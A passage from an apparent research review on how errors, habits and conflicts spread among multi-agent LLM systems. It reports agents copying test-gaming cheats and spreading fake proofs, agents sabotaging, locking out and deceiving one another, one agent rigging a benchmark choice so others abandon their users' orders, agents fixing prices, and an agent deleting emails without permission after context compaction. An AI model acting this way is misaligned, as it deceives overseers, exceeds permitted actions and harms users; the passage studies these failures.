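A one-way chain never meets the growth condition, because no path leads back to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is zero and βρ(A) cannot exceed δ. Yet the codeword reached 92% coverage. The condition describes how a claim grows by circulating among agents, whereas a claim in a chain only has to pass each link once. With β = 0.92, it would get through all four links at the first attempt 72% of the time. For a chain, β and the number of links are more informative than the spectral radius.

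The model also assumes that the claim stays the same as it spreads. In the long chains that Ghafouri and Ferrara studied, expressions of doubt usually disappeared within three hops, so "probably approved" may soon become "approved". "Approved" is easier to act on and may well have a higher β. Xie and colleagues' codeword test counted only exact copies, and they acknowledge that a yes-or-no measure of adoption can miss a gradual shift in meaning.

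A third assumption is that sources act independently. The formula gives three agents that copied one note the same influence as three that each checked the invoices. The model also has no term for disagreement, so an agent that rejects the claim has no influence.

This last omission might explain why Yu and colleagues' results on topology don't fit. They tested 540 invented claims on ten models. Asked alone, the models accepted at most 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds, average acceptance ranged from 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. For most models, acceptance hardly depended on which agents could message which. With GPT-5.5, it was 52.3% in a mesh, 50.5% in a tree and 48.3% in a network of two communities.

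With the Qwen models, the mesh was also the slowest to reach its last switch to acceptance, which came after 5.07 rounds on average, compared with 3.73 in the two-community network. The model would predict faster spread in the mesh. Yu and colleagues suggest that agents with more neighbours receive more conflicting messages, which delays acceptance. The differences in final acceptance were probably small partly because all agents searched the same simulated web, so they shared a source in every topology.

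It is also unclear how much repetition matters, because acceptance stayed high even when the five ordinary agents never published anything. The promoter's articles and the direct messages were apparently enough to sustain it.

### When later agents reduce errors

Passing an answer from one agent to another can also improve it. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 short chains of agents, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics ranging from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers split the answers into claims and used reference facts and a judge model to score how poorly supported they were, from 0 to 1.

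The average error score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains and from 0.422 to 0.272, or about 36%, in the three-agent chains. From one agent to the next, agents corrected 35.2% of claims and made 19.4% less misleading. Errors persisted in 21.3% of cases and got worse in 7.3%. Agents also deleted or overcorrected 15.2% of claims, so a lower error score can partly reflect answers that contain less information. These deletions and overcorrections may also be why factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains.

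Some of the improvement may come from the choice of models. The published averages imply that in the main experiment GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA-3-70B, which had the lowest error score, always went third. When the order was changed so that GPT-5.3 went last, chains finished at 0.326 or 0.338, about a fifth below the 0.418 it scored when it went first. Seeing earlier answers therefore does seem to help, though by less than the main figure suggests. The paper's design also includes chains of five and seven agents, but it gives no results for them.

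In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) found that false claims tended to die out in a network with feedback when no errors were deliberately inserted. Six agents answered factual questions over five rounds, and the study estimated a reproduction number, which is roughly how many further adoptions each false claim causes. A claim tends to die out when this number is below 1. For runs without inserted errors, the paper gives 0.34 in one place and 0.04 in another, but both are well below 1. The number rose above 1 in some runs with inserted errors, and networks with a few highly connected hubs did worst.

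The kind of claim probably explains much of the contrast with the outdated notice. An agent can check a statement about photosynthesis against what it already knows, but it can't check whether a company has moved its data. Yu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The Qwen models accepted 98.1% of invented claims about commerce, where new products appear all the time, compared with 72.4% of those about mathematics.

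Discussion among agents may help less than people assume. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave misleading passages to one, two or all three agents in a team, without telling any of them to deceive. They compared each debate with a vote among three agents that answered separately, with the same number misinformed. When one agent was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7–12 percentage points less accurate. When two or three were misinformed, debate usually did better, by up to 24 points when the agents voted at the end.

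The misinformed agent disagreed with the others more often than other agents did, but it wasn't unusually persuasive. When agents disagreed with it, they switched to its answer no more often than to any other dissenter's. Speaking order also mattered, which a single β can't represent either. Others adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first.

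Links between agents carry corrections as well as errors. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with six agents running GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. They either made one agent give a wrong answer or gave it the right one. In both cases, the change was more likely to affect the team's final answer when there were more links. Overall accuracy was highest with an intermediate number of links. Cutting links to contain mistakes therefore also makes it harder for an agent that has noticed a mistake to correct the others.

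### Tracking where each claim came from

Xie and colleagues' remedy is to check the messages between agents without removing the links. Software between the agents splits each message into individual claims and records where each one came from and what it depends on. It then compares each new claim with those it has already confirmed. If the new claim follows from them, the software passes it on. If it contradicts them, the software returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. It treats any other claim as uncertain.

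The three settings differ in how they treat uncertain claims. The fastest setting passes them on with a label and keeps them out of the confirmed record. The balanced setting also checks uncertain claims that come from hubs, and the strict setting checks every uncertain claim. The table compares these settings with a simpler method in which agents review their own messages before sending them. The figures are averages over three frameworks and several kinds of inserted error.

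| Method | Final result free of the error | Usable and error-free result | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Fast tracking | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced tracking | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strict tracking | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The paper's claim that tracking prevents final spread in at least 89% of runs refers to these averages. In one LangGraph test, the fast setting prevented it in only 58.3% of runs. The researchers also built their own reference collection for the checks, so it probably suited the tasks better than a company's records would.

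Most of the benefit came from the least intensive setting, which labels uncertain claims but doesn't investigate them. But keeping a record does very little by itself. When the researchers kept the checks but removed the power to block or return a claim, only 3.1% of final results were free of the error, compared with 2.2% for teams with no protection.

Tracking also slowed the spread but didn't bring it below the model's threshold. In AutoGen, the fast setting reduced the fitted β from 0.26 to 0.05 and final coverage from 76% to 17%. But βρ(A) still exceeded δ by 0.15, so the model predicts that while a claim is rare, the number of agents holding it would double about every five rounds. A short job can finish before this matters, but in a team that runs for days, the claim might still reach most of the agents. The experiments didn't run long enough to test this.

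## How groups of agents settle on shared judgements and habits

An agent with the right access can check a claim such as "the vendor invoices are approved" because it is either true or false. Much of what a team settles on can't be checked this way, such as a common name for each vendor, a shared sense of what makes an invoice suspicious, or a habitual response when a rule gets in the way of finishing a task. These can form without anyone deciding on them, as agents respond to one another, and the result may differ from what any of the agents would have done alone.

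### How a weak leaning becomes a strong one

Suppose a group chooses between two equally good names by majority vote, and each agent has a 55% chance of voting for the first. The first name wins about 69% of the time with 25 agents, 84% with 101 and 99.9% with 1,001. Each agent's preference is equally weak in every group, but chance affects the result less as the group grows.

Agents that respond to each other can create a shared leaning, whereas a vote can only magnify one that already exists. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, where groups of 24 agents played a naming game. Two random agents at a time each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's context included its last five encounters but didn't mention a wider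 group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter within 15 rounds.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when the models had shown no preference at the start. The researchers traced the cause using a simpler game with only two letters, Q and M. Agents running Llama 3.1 70B chose M in 50.8% of first moves, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. They nearly always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch.

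The difference appeared at the third encounter, among agents that had failed to match twice with different letters. They switched to M 85% of the time if their latest partner had played M, but switched to Q only 45% of the time if that partner had played Q. M therefore gained a small advantage, which grew as agents met others that already used it. Testing the model's first choice would not have revealed this preference, because it depends on a history that only interaction produces.

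The researchers also tested what share of a group had to always use the other letter to overturn a settled convention. It ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. With Llama 3.1, groups that started out agreeing on the weaker letter abandoned it without any such agents.

### Why the size of the group matters

Two years later, the same researchers and a fourth colleague studied what happens as the group grows. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents chose between two words in each game, drawn from eleven pairs used in earlier work on social bias, such as "man" and "woman". The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B, none of them recent.

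An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters can be in only 1,365 memory states. The researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing each word in every state, then used these probabilities to simulate the game. This made very large groups practical to study, and the results closely matched games played by the models directly.

Interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways. The table gives examples that occurred with both Llama and GPT-4o in groups of 24.

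| Effect of interaction | Word pair | First choice of single agents | Word the group favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnified a preference | American, Mexican | Leaned towards "Mexican" | "Mexican", more strongly |
| Created a preference | White, African | Roughly even | "African" |
| Overturned a preference | straight, gay | Leaned towards "straight" | "gay" |

The direction also depended on the model. When choosing between "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same initial preference, but groups running Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while those running GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

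Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o, the chance of settling on "African" rather than "White" was 59.9% for three agents, 72.0% for ten, 98.1% for a hundred and 100% for a thousand. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Llama switched from "straight" to "gay" only in groups of six or more, so a trial with three agents would have led to the wrong prediction for larger groups.

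To explain this, the researchers used a mean-field theory, which describes a group so large that chance differences between agents average out. Let xₖ be the share of agents in memory state k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j).

The first term removes agents from state k when they next interact, and the double sum adds those that end up there. If every agent remembers only one word, the group is at a fixed point, where the shares stop changing. For most combinations of model and words, either only one word's fixed point was stable, or both were but the group started in the basin of attraction of the stronger word. A basin of attraction is the set of starting positions that lead to the same outcome. (With Llama and the pair "less" and "more", neither fixed point was stable,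 so large groups kept using both words.)

A simplified example shows how this can make the outcome predictable even when agents start out neutral. Suppose a word wins whenever at least 45% of agents use it in the first round, and each agent's first choice is a coin toss. The word falls short 38% of the time in a group of ten, but less than 0.1% of the time in a group of 1,000. On average, half the agents choose the word, and a large group rarely strays far enough from that average to miss the 45% threshold.

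The game has no task or user, so the agents have no request to drift from. Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean a gap between the group's choice and its members' initial preferences. All the agents in a group ran the same model, and any two could meet. In a version where agents gave short reasons for their choices, interaction still created preferences that grew with group size, but the researchers haven't yet established whether interaction also overturns preferences. The results are better evidence that small trials can mislead than of what a working team would settle on.

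A convention can matter much more when money is involved. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each told to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

### Judgements from divided evidence

A group can also reach a poor judgement because its members never combine what they know. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985 (*Consilience*, 2026). In these tasks, the facts that everyone has favour a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by combining the facts that each member alone has. People often fail to do this. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cites a review of 65 studies in which groups spent much more time on shared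 facts than on unique ones.

In one task from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), four agents choose a place of refuge. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels across a bridge, that East Town offers shelter through a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the only remaining route is the driveway to North Hill.

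Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The agents could use a private fact once one of them mentioned it, but they rarely tried to find out what others knew. Larger groups did worse. People had a similar problem on the three tasks used for comparison. Discussion raised their accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, but people with all the facts reached 60.4%.

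Anthropic ran a version with newer models in August 2026. Groups of four agents chose between two options in situations such as hiring someone or buying a property, with 400 episodes per model. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for the other Claude models. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time. Most of the models did worse than the 50% expected by chance, which is likely when the shared evidence favours the wrong option and discussion doesn't correct it.

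### Why more trust isn't a general remedy

Giving more weight to a lone dissenter might help these groups, but it could also let one unreliable agent mislead the others. A second Anthropic experiment shows this danger. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the listener had no warning that any scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed close to 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

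Suppose a group of agents is choosing between two options, and the evidence so far makes A four times as likely to be right as B. One agent then reports evidence for B. If the others treat such reports as 90% reliable, the probability of B rises from 20% to 69%, and the group switches to B. If they treat them as 60% reliable, it rises only to 27%, and the group stays with A. Switching is right if the agent has a true fact that nobody else has, and wrong if the agent is lying. Raising trust in every source therefore makes the group more likely to follow a lying agent as well as an honest dissenter.

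The listener needs to estimate each source's reliability separately. Contradictions can help, because a lying scout disagrees with other scouts about the same facts, whereas an agent with a true private fact may disagree only with the group's conclusion. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other. Anthropic points out that human societies rely on reputation, courts and peer review to decide whom to believe, and that agents have no equivalent yet.

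### When dissent stays private

Trusting a dissenting agent doesn't help a group if that agent stays silent. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, modelled when a correct minority can win over a group. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer instead of its own with probability c. If it does, it adopts that answer as its own with probability a. Agents that state their own answers may reconsider when they see disagreement, and γ (gamma) is the net rate at which this leads them to the correct answer.

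When nearly everyone is wrong, the number of agents with the right answer changes each round by a factor of

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The correct minority's growth factor per round is above 1, meaning the minority grows, if c, the fraction of the time that agents withhold their dissent, is below γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold is about 0.55. The minority then grows by 27% per round if agents withhold their dissent 30% of the time, and shrinks by 17% if they withhold it 70% of the time.

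The researchers estimated these rates for nine models by comparing each agent's public answer with the one it gave separately when told that no one would see it. The benefit of discussion shrank as withholding rose above the threshold, and instructing agents to answer honestly reduced withholding. Reasoning models withheld less, but they more often adopted the majority's answer as their own, and discussion helped them more when the researchers switched reasoning off.

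In a follow-up experiment, making every agent withhold its dissent nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion for all four models tested. Requiring agents to state their dissent helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave the same answers in public as in private.

### Debates that lose the question

Discussion can also make a good answer worse. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, call this "problem drift". They score the group's answer after each round and count the debate as having drifted if the score is lower at the end of several rounds than at the start.

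In the main experiment, three agents running Llama 3.1 70B discussed each question for seven rounds. In 99% of debates the agents first agreed within two rounds, so most of the discussion took place after that first agreement. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, 8.7% of answers got worse between the first and last rounds and 4.0% got better. Scores fell at some point during the debate in 7–16% of cases on knowledge and reasoning tasks and in 21% of cases on a test of following instructions.

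The figure was 75–89% on summarising, paraphrasing and translation. This probably overstates the damage, because the score for these tasks measures similarity to a reference text and can fall when agents reword a good answer. Eight human experts read 170 excerpts from drifting debates and found no clear error in 29 of them. The most common problem, found in 60 excerpts, was a lack of progress. Agents that had run out of substantial objections kept proposing small changes, some of which made the answer worse.

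Drift is difficult to detect without an answer key. A judge model caught 57% of the drifting turns, but only 15% of the turns it flagged were drifting. When the researchers used the true scores to find the drifting turns and regenerated them, the number of drifting debates fell from 49 to about 36 out of 373.

Studies from 2026 suggest that extra rounds of debate usually add little but aren't always harmful. *L-MAD* (2026) found that accuracy in legal reasoning gradually fell as debates got longer. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that accuracy mostly levelled off with more rounds, and that adding agents improved it more reliably. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), which tested how well agents translate written problems into mathematical models, found that most of the improvement came in the first round. Further rounds raised accuracy from 71.0% to 74.0% on a hard problem set, but accuracy on an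 easier set fell from 93.4% to 92.5% in the third round.

The mix of models in a group may also matter. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compares teams of different models with teams running a single model on two optimisation tasks where lower scores are better. On one task, the mixed teams scored 889, 72 and 274 in successive rounds, while the single-model teams scored 436, 132 and 66. The mixed teams got worse after exchanging their full solutions, perhaps because they stopped exploring different approaches. The other task showed the same pattern, although the mixed team still finished ahead. Two tasks are too few to support a general rule.

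### When interpretation is the task

Social scientists often label passages of text by theme, a practice called qualitative coding. Two careful readers can choose different labels for the same passage, and the difference may be informative. This makes qualitative coding a useful task for detecting a loss of nuance.

Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, ran 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five models labelled online comments that human readers had disagreed about. Each model proposed a short label, then revised it after reading summaries of what the others had written. For one comment, the first labels included "Criticizing Enabling Culture", "Compassionate Condemnation" and "Misguided Compassion". All five models ended up with "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique", which sounds thorough but omits the idea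 that compassion itself may be misguided. In another discussion, five similar labels became "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", which is clearer than most of the originals and loses little.

The researchers also estimated the labels' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways they differ. It fell from 7.9 to 0.6 in groups of three and from 7.7 to 0.4 in groups of five, but hardly changed in pairs. More than half of each drop came at the first exchange, much as constraints in delegated tasks tend to disappear at the first handoff. The exact values mean little when labels become nearly identical, and with no correct answer to compare the labels with, the measure can't be used to distinguish useful agreement from lost nuance.

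Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, used datasets from education, law, sociology and medicine that already had reference labels. Two agents running GPT-4o-mini labelled the texts, discussed their disagreements and labelled everything again. Their agreement was above 0.85 for every label, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But their accuracy ranged from 0.31 to 0.89 on a score that penalises both missed and wrongly applied labels, so high agreement between two copies of one model was a poor guide to whether the labels were right.

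Accuracy in the second round of labelling was higher after discussions that were longer and left more conflicts unresolved. Kim and Mitchell suggest that arguments over borderline cases clarify what a label covers. The finding is only a correlation, but it is a reason to record disagreements instead of pushing the agents to settle them.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can also pick up habits that their instructions forbid. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, a form of cheating in which an agent exploits a flaw in the grading to get a passing score. The agents worked on programming problems that each included one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Their instructions prohibited any trick to get past the test and told them to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. An honest agent could therefore submit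 correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and analysis fixed in advance, on a total of 20,111 agents. (An agent that took part in several rounds counts once per round.) Most ran GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, these agents cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. The table shows how often they cheated depending on what they saw, with figures from several experiments.

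| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat, and the same warning | 20% |

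Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take the word "accepted" as permission, or they may learn a working method from the earlier submission. The evidence supports both. The same cheat spread much more when the record marked it as accepted, which suggests permission. Many agents also copied rejected cheats, and an anonymous example of a working cheat raised cheating among agents working alone from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, which suggests that the example itself also matters.

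In the first round, 33% of team members cheated even though the shared record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

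Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unmarked work of six neighbours. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the first of two problems, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Whether one agent's cheating spreads seems to depend heavily on the task.

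The model also affects how often agents cheat. When agents could see one accepted cheat, 86% of those running GPT-4.1 cheated, as did 58% of those running GPT-5.6 Terra. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result may not hold for all Claude models, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

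### A change in norms, with a misreading inside it

In the vendor-payment example, the manager's condition disappeared from the messages, but here every agent had the rule against cheating in its own instructions, in the original words, so no handoff had weakened it. The agents' behavior under the rule changed, which is better described as drift in norms than drift in meaning. The first-round cheating wasn't drift, though, because those agents had seen nothing from their teammates.

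Differences in interpretation still contributed. The label "accepted" meant only that the code had passed the automatic check's visible tests, but some agents treated it as a decision that the method was allowed. One wrote that past records suggested the approach "was deemed acceptable". The payment worker made the same kind of mistake when it read "approved" as the manager's consent.

The habit was also weaker outside the conversation in which it began. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively.

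The experiments resemble the work of real coding teams in one important way, since such teams also share a repository and rely on automatic tests. They are otherwise artificial, because each problem contained a test that no honest solution could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results show how readily a bad example can spread under these conditions, but not how often one would arise in ordinary work.

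A case at Google DeepMind was closer to real use because nobody planted the cheat. According to tbreak, a technology news site, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro were working on 71 mathematical conjectures when one found a flaw in the program that checked their proofs. Within 27 minutes, fake solutions had spread through a shared library to every problem still open. Other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints, but nobody was monitoring the complaint box, as skybrian notes in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, a post on the discussion site Tildes.

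## How agents drift apart through shared files and memory

Agents can influence one another without exchanging messages. In the vendor-payment example, the checker could have changed a column in a shared spreadsheet from "open" to "approved" instead of writing a note. The payment worker would have read the column and paid. Codebases, job queues and memory files work much the same way. Each agent starts from what earlier agents left behind, which shows what they did but often not why.

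### Decisions that nobody wrote down

The best-known warning about this is *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It describes a system that has to copy Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent misunderstands its task and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., while another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original.

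Sending both subagents the full request might prevent that misunderstanding. But the bird and the background could still come out in clashing styles, because each subagent has to pick a style without seeing the other's choice. Quoting the user more faithfully wouldn't prevent this, since the user never mentioned a style. In Yan's words, "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." Yan advised developers to use a single agent that works through the task in order, and to rule out designs in which agents act without seeing each other's full traces.

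Anthropic published its case for multi-agent research the next day. On its internal research tests, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. The two posts are more compatible than their titles suggest. Research subagents mostly read, and reading a web page doesn't change it for other agents. Anthropic also said that most coding tasks have less work that agents can do in parallel than research does, and that tasks with many dependencies were a poor fit for teams.

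Both companies have since refined their positions. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, still objects to several agents writing in parallel, but reports that teams work well when one agent does all the writing and the others advise or criticize. Devin's reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed code change, about 58% of them severe, even though the same system wrote the code. It works best when it shares no context with the coding agent beforehand. Yan's earlier advice was to share everything, but a reviewer has to question decisions, which is easier if it hasn't read the reasoning behind them.

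Cognition now sells a coordinator, announced in *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), that gives parts of a task to other Devins working in parallel, each on its own virtual machine, and resolves any conflicts between them. A month later, Yan wrote that such coordinators tend to wrongly assume they share state with the agents they start, and that those agents don't pass on discoveries that affect the other agents unless developers specifically work on getting them to.

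Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) recommends starting with one agent, because some teams had spent months on elaborate designs and then found that better instructions for a single agent worked as well. If developers do use several agents, it advises dividing the work by the context each part needs. For example, the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons the code was written that way.

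*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* nevertheless describes how Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, had 16 agents working in parallel write a working 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, for just under $20,000. The agents had no orchestrator. Each claimed a task by creating a file with the task's name, and if a second agent tried to claim the same task, git, the software that tracked their changes, forced it to choose another.

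This worked while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one large task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files, so each agent could look for bugs in different files. A compiler also has an unusually clear standard of success. Yan notes that this is generally true of large public demonstrations of agent teams, but not of most real software.

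### Code that never came together

In August 2026, Anthropic tested shared work without such a clear standard. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers tried three sets of instructions: one told the agents to form teams, another prescribed the types of team, and the third made one agent the chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and the games were consistently bad.

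The models differed in how they coordinated. In swarms of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests (proposed changes to the common code) and those running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few of these became part of the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents also merged a smaller share of their pull requests as the swarms grew.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by staying out of each other's files. Anthropic measured code sharing by calculating, for each file an agent worked on, what share of the code other agents had written. It then averaged these shares, giving more weight to files where the agent had written more code. Suppose an agent wrote 900 of the 1,000 lines in one file and 100 of the 1,000 lines in another. Others wrote 10% of the first and 90% of the second, so the agent's score is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1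 × 90%, or 18%. Only Sonnet 5 had both a relatively high score and a high share of merged changes.

Two agents' changes can merge successfully even if the agents had different games in mind. Git detects a conflict when two changes affect the same lines, but it would combine a Mario background with a realistic bird. Agents that keep to their own files can therefore avoid visible conflicts even when they interpret the task differently. It isn't possible to tell from Anthropic's two measures how often this happened.

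### When every agent makes the same choice

Unstated decisions can also cause trouble when agents make the same one. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work in the repository) "mvp-game-loop". Agents with the same model and similar contexts tend to do the same thing, even when they have many options.

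In the second experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Asking a slow queue more often is sensible when only one agent does it, but here each agent's requests slowed the queue for the others, which gave them a reason to ask even more often.

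Each of these agents was still doing its assigned job, and they had no differences of interpretation to resolve, but they lacked a shared rule about how often to ask. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on one, though whether they would use it well depends on the model and its instructions. The figures come from a single run, so they illustrate how badly this can go but may not be typical.

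### Three incompatible orders

In the third experiment, the researchers deliberately created a conflict. Three agents running the same model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. The agents had four hours per episode, and the researchers ran 120 episodes with each model.

All the models soon treated the other agents' changes as deliberate obstruction. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other out and disguised their own software so that the others would leave it alone. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting out the rest or didn't end, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly ended within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, though in some of them one agent first won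 by force and then reversed this.

The conflict arose because the agents' orders were incompatible, though each agent had understood its own correctly. Agents then made it worse by mistaking one another for saboteurs. This is an easy mistake on a shared machine, where a saboteur and an agent with different orders both keep undoing one's work. Many of the truces came after agents worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions, and some agents apologised, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to decide.

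But a truce isn't always what the users would have wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to compare the three languages' performance and let the winner keep the program. In one, the agent that favoured Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but suit Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two accepted defeat and gave up what their users had ordered. The agents had ended the conflict by replacing their instructions with a rule of their own.

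### Memory as a handoff to a later self

An agent working alone also depends on a handoff during compaction, when a summary replaces the older part of its context. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes this summary as a prediction of what the agent will need for the rest of the session.

Wang and colleagues found in *Lost in Context Compaction* that the summaries often leave out constraints. They also tested what an agent does after its context is summarized. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, a summary replaced it and the user sent a neutral message such as "continue".

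The agent deleted no emails in any of the 100 sessions before the summary, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of them afterwards. The summary omitted the constraint in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept it (8%). In the session the paper describes in detail, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. Repeating the constraint in the first message after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

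Newer models show a similar loss in much longer jobs. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 three kinds of work, including rebuilding a program from its behaviour and documentation. For that task, the agent had to follow three rules against cheating: not copy the original, not use the internet, and write its own implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two.

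The first summary removed about as many rules as the next nine combined. If every summary had dropped a third of the remaining rules, only 0.05 of a rule would have been left from the original three after ten summaries, compared with about one in the experiment. Most of the loss came early, as it did when agents delegated tasks to each other.

The agents' scores barely reflected this. For the two models with the largest contexts that regularly needed summaries, scores hardly changed whether compaction came early and often or late and seldom. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread its files to see what it has built and what remains, but it can't recover a rule that appeared only in the user's first message once a summary drops it. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions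 of what to build.

To let agents recover what a summary leaves out, Salle and colleagues saved the whole conversation to a file before summarising it and told the agent where the file was. This didn't improve scores. With GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, the score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. These scores measure the work itself, so they don't show whether the saved file helped agents keep to the rules. But an agent has no reason to open the file unless it suspects that the summary left something out.

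### Old instructions that keep their influence

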